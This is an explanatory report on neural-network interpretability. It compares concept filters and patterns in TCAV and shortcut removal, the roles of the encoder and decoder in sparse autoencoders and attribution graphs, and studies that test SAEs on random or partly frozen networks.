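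Such errors affect TCAV, a popular test of whether a network's prediction depends on a concept. For each image with the concept, TCAV multiplies the gradient of the class score by the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the product is positive, and researchers read 0.5 as no influence. In a two-dimensional experiment by Pahde and colleagues, the classifier has weights of (1, −1) and the concept lies along (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output. If the remaining variation lies along (1, 0), a probe for the concept must use only the second neuron, so it points along (0, 1). Its product with the classifier's weights is −1, so the concept appears to lower the class score. A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so even a small error in the CAV moves the TCAV score to 0 or 1.

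Pahde and colleagues tested three image classifiers, VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, on data with known concepts. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-photograph dataset, and brightened 20% of the X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. Their third dataset contains artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All the other parts are random.

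They made pairs of images with and without each concept and used the difference in activations as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets, the patterns aligned better with this direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The classifier was better at telling which images contained the concept. Rescaling the activations first improved the alignment of the classifier weights, but the patterns still aligned better. The comparison somewhat favours patterns, because a difference of means estimates the average of the same paired differences.

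The TCAV results on the artificial birds don't depend on that definition. The networks had to use the part that defined each class, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while classifier directions gave scores closer to 0.5, understating how much the networks depended on the part. For ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

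Pahde and colleagues also used the directions to remove the shortcuts. They continued training each network with a penalty on the squared product of its gradient and the CAV, then added the timestamp or the extra brightness to every test image. The table shows the resulting accuracy, and its fourth column gives the best result from four kinds of linear classifier.

| Network | Task | No correction | Best classifier direction | Pattern |
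|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | skin | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | bone age | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | skin | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | bone age | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | skin | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | bone age | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern did best in five of the six comparisons. Pahde and colleagues suggest that in the sixth, other useful signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction, the weakness described above. On unaltered skin photographs, however, correcting with the pattern lowered ResNet18's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.76, while the worst classifier direction lowered it only to 0.82. For band-aids, which appear in the original skin photographs, all directions gave similar accuracy, partly because ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 hardly relied on band-aids even before the correction.

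Pahde and colleagues recommend patterns for some tasks, but they consider the classifier's weights better for deciding whether an image contains a concept.

### The direction matters more than the attribution method

The penalty in these experiments is the square of an attribution to a concept. Fel and colleagues asked whether a different attribution method would change the result. They split a network at one layer and call the part above it the readout. For a linear readout s(z) = w · z + b and a concept direction v of length 1, the common methods give the following scores.

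| Method | Attribution to the concept |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | w · v |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, deletion | (z · v)(w · v) |
| Adding noise of size ξ along v | ξ (w · v) |
| Swapping in the amount a from another example | (a − z · v)(w · v) |

For a linear readout, every score contains the factor w · v, so squaring a score and averaging over the data gives (w · v)² times a positive constant. The resulting penalties differ only in strength. If at least one of the best solutions for the task satisfies w · v = 0, all the penalties lead to the same solutions. This argument doesn't carry over to non-linear readouts, where the gradient can vary from example to example.

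Choosing the wrong direction v, however, can reverse the conclusion. The table uses the activations (t + e, e) from above, with the pattern (1, 0) and the filter (1, −1), which is left unscaled for simplicity.

| Readout weights | Output | Product with the pattern | Product with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | t + 2e | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | e | 0 | −1 |

A penalty along the filter would miss the first readout, which depends on the concept, and penalize the second, which doesn't. The filter also fails for erasing a concept. Subtracting the activations' component along the pattern leaves (0, e), which doesn't contain t. Subtracting the component along the filter leaves t/2 + e in both neurons, so another linear readout can still recover some of the concept.

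Fel and colleagues tested the choice of direction on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine birds with land or water backgrounds. In the training data, every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained linear and non-linear readouts on top of a fixed image network and penalised reliance on the background direction. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst.

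They compared a whole family of directions, each of which maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the concept and the activations along v, and V is the variance of the activations along v. With γ = 0, only the correlation counts and the result is the least-squares probe. With γ = 1, the result is exactly the difference of means. As γ grows further, the direction turns towards the one in which the activations vary most. For the activations (t + e, e), the three directions compare as follows.

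| Direction, scaled to length 1 | R² | V | R² × V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern, (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest variance, (0.85, 0.53) | 0.28 | 2.62 | 0.72 |

On Waterbirds, penalising the direction at γ = 0, the filter, gave a worst-group accuracy of about 61% for the linear readout and 63% for the non-linear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. Fel and colleagues think the filter did badly because the activations hardly vary along it, so penalising it does not stop the readout from using the directions in which the background has a large effect.

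The experiment supports moving away from the filter more than it supports using the difference of means in particular. The non-linear readout did about 1.5 percentage points better near γ = 1.5 than at γ = 1. Fel and colleagues prefer the difference of means partly because a simple formula gives it directly. The result also comes from a single dataset and a background that strongly affects the activations, though it agrees with most of what Pahde and colleagues found on other networks and tasks.

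### Encoders read and decoders write

Probes and differences of means require labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to reproduce the activations of one layer of a larger network, using a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Researchers call these units features and hope that each one stands for a single concept. In the basic version, the activation of feature j and the reconstruction of z are

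f_j = ReLU(e_j · z + b_j)

ẑ = Σ_j f_j d_j + c

where b_j and c are constants. The encoder vector e_j determines when the feature is active, so it acts as a filter. The decoder vector d_j is what the feature adds to the reconstruction, and Fel and colleagues identify it with the pattern. The match is close. For fixed feature activations, the decoder with the smallest squared error comes from regressing z on all the features together, which is also how one can derive Haufe's patterns.

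Suppose an SAE has two features with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder vectors that recover both features exactly are (1, −1) and (0, 1). If the activations are (0.6, 0.1), the encoder returns 0.5 and 0.1, and the decoder reproduces the activations as 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 1). The first feature has the same filter and pattern as the signal in the two-input model, because the second feature acts as the distractor.

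Encoder and decoder vectors coincide only if the decoder vectors are at right angles to each other. An SAE usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, so its decoder vectors cannot all be at right angles. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify which concept to penalise.

### Both directions in an attribution graph

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, show how features in a language model affect each other while it processes a particular text. The features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input instead of reproducing one set of activations. Ameisen and colleagues hold some of the model's other calculations fixed at their values for that text, including where the model directs its attention. The effect of one feature on the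 input of another is then linear. In the simplest case, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = f_s × (d_s · e_t)

The source's activation measures how strongly it is active, its decoder vector determines what it writes, and the target's encoder vector determines what the target reads. The full formula adds up the contributions from every layer the source writes to and includes the fixed attention.

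Suppose source A has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0), and source B has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (1, 1). Together they write (5, 3). A target with the encoder vector (1, −1) reads 5 − 3 = 2. The edges are 2 × 1 = 2 from A and 3 × 0 = 0 from B, which add up to the right total. If the target's decoder vector were (1, 0), someone who used it by mistake would get edges of 2 and 3 and conclude that B mattered more than A.

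PatternAttribution also multiplies an activation, a pattern and a filter, but its pattern and filter belong to the same neuron. In an attribution graph, the pattern belongs to the source and the filter to the target. An edge's weight is therefore the source's activation times the gradient of the target's input with respect to that activation, which is gradient times input applied to features. Like the channel attributions of Olah and colleagues, the weight can be negative for a feature that only helps to cancel noise in another, so a negative weight doesn't show that the feature is evidence against what the target represents.

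### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers use SAEs to find out what a network has learned, so an SAE trained on a network with random weights should look worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies with the trained weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual representation.

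Heap and colleagues judged the SAEs mainly by automated interpretability, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The model then receives further passages with some words marked and predicts, from the description alone, whether the marked words activate the feature. They scored 100 features per SAE on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

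In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations broadly as well in both cases. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random weights narrowed as the models got larger. This may explain why earlier researchers found a clear difference between trained and random single-layer models. Another team found a clear difference in models that play chess, but Heap and colleagues think chess positions lack the sparse structure of language, in which most concepts appear rarely.

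That structure could produce the result without any learning. If activations are a sum of features, z = Σ_j f_j d_j, then multiplying them by a random matrix M gives

M z = Σ_j f_j (M d_j)

Every decoder vector changes direction, but the features can still be active on exactly the same words. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, so it can stay the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which explanation accounts for their main result.

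Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features become more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex with depth. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to describe and gets a high score, even though it requires no training. Heap and colleagues therefore argue that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs find more in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more.

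Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers considered the result valid but thought the scoring procedure explained part of it, according to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data instead of the model. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the related criticism that scores based on written descriptions mix up the quality of the description with the interpretability of the feature.

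Two papers from June 2026 suggest better checks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeats the comparison on the language model GPT-2 and again finds high scores for a random network. But the features didn't reappear when the SAE was trained again on the same network from a different random start, so the paper proposes stability as an additional test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's individual dimensions for features instead of using SAEs. Among 200 candidates in each of three random models, the search found a single feature, and the words that activated it had nothing in common. Some methods therefore distinguish trained from random networks, which makes it harder to attribute the SAE result to the data alone.

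### Random directions inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors (the patterns, in this report's terms) at random values and trained only the encoder vectors (the filters). In another, they fixed the encoder vectors at random values and trained the decoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting direction.

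The table gives results for one type of SAE with 73,728 features, trained on a layer of Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 activations. "Detection" is how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, where 0.5 is chance. "Editing" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
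| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their random versions match fully trained SAEs is too strong for the versions with fully frozen parts, which explained much less of the variance and did worse at editing. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 comparisons of detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Small differences are hard to interpret because many standard SAE measures are noisier than researchers had assumed, as Chanin found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

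The soft-frozen version comes closest to the trained one, but its decoder is far from random. A vector that turns by 37 degrees towards a true feature direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions among 2,304 neurons typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The 37-degree limit therefore leaves plenty of room for learning, though no decoder vector is likely to match a true direction closely.

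The difference between filter and pattern also helps explain the interpretability scores. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. This score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was free to learn. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The similar scores of the first two SAEs are therefore good evidence that the score depends little on whether the decoder vectors are right, and only weak evidence that learning doesn't matter.

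To test the decoder vectors directly, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of the three came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per example, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real language models, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong directions. Heap and colleagues also used TopK SAEs, so a weaker type of SAE can't explain their result. On Gemma-2-2B, though, where the true directions are unknown, TopK's frozen versions again came close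 to the fully trained one.
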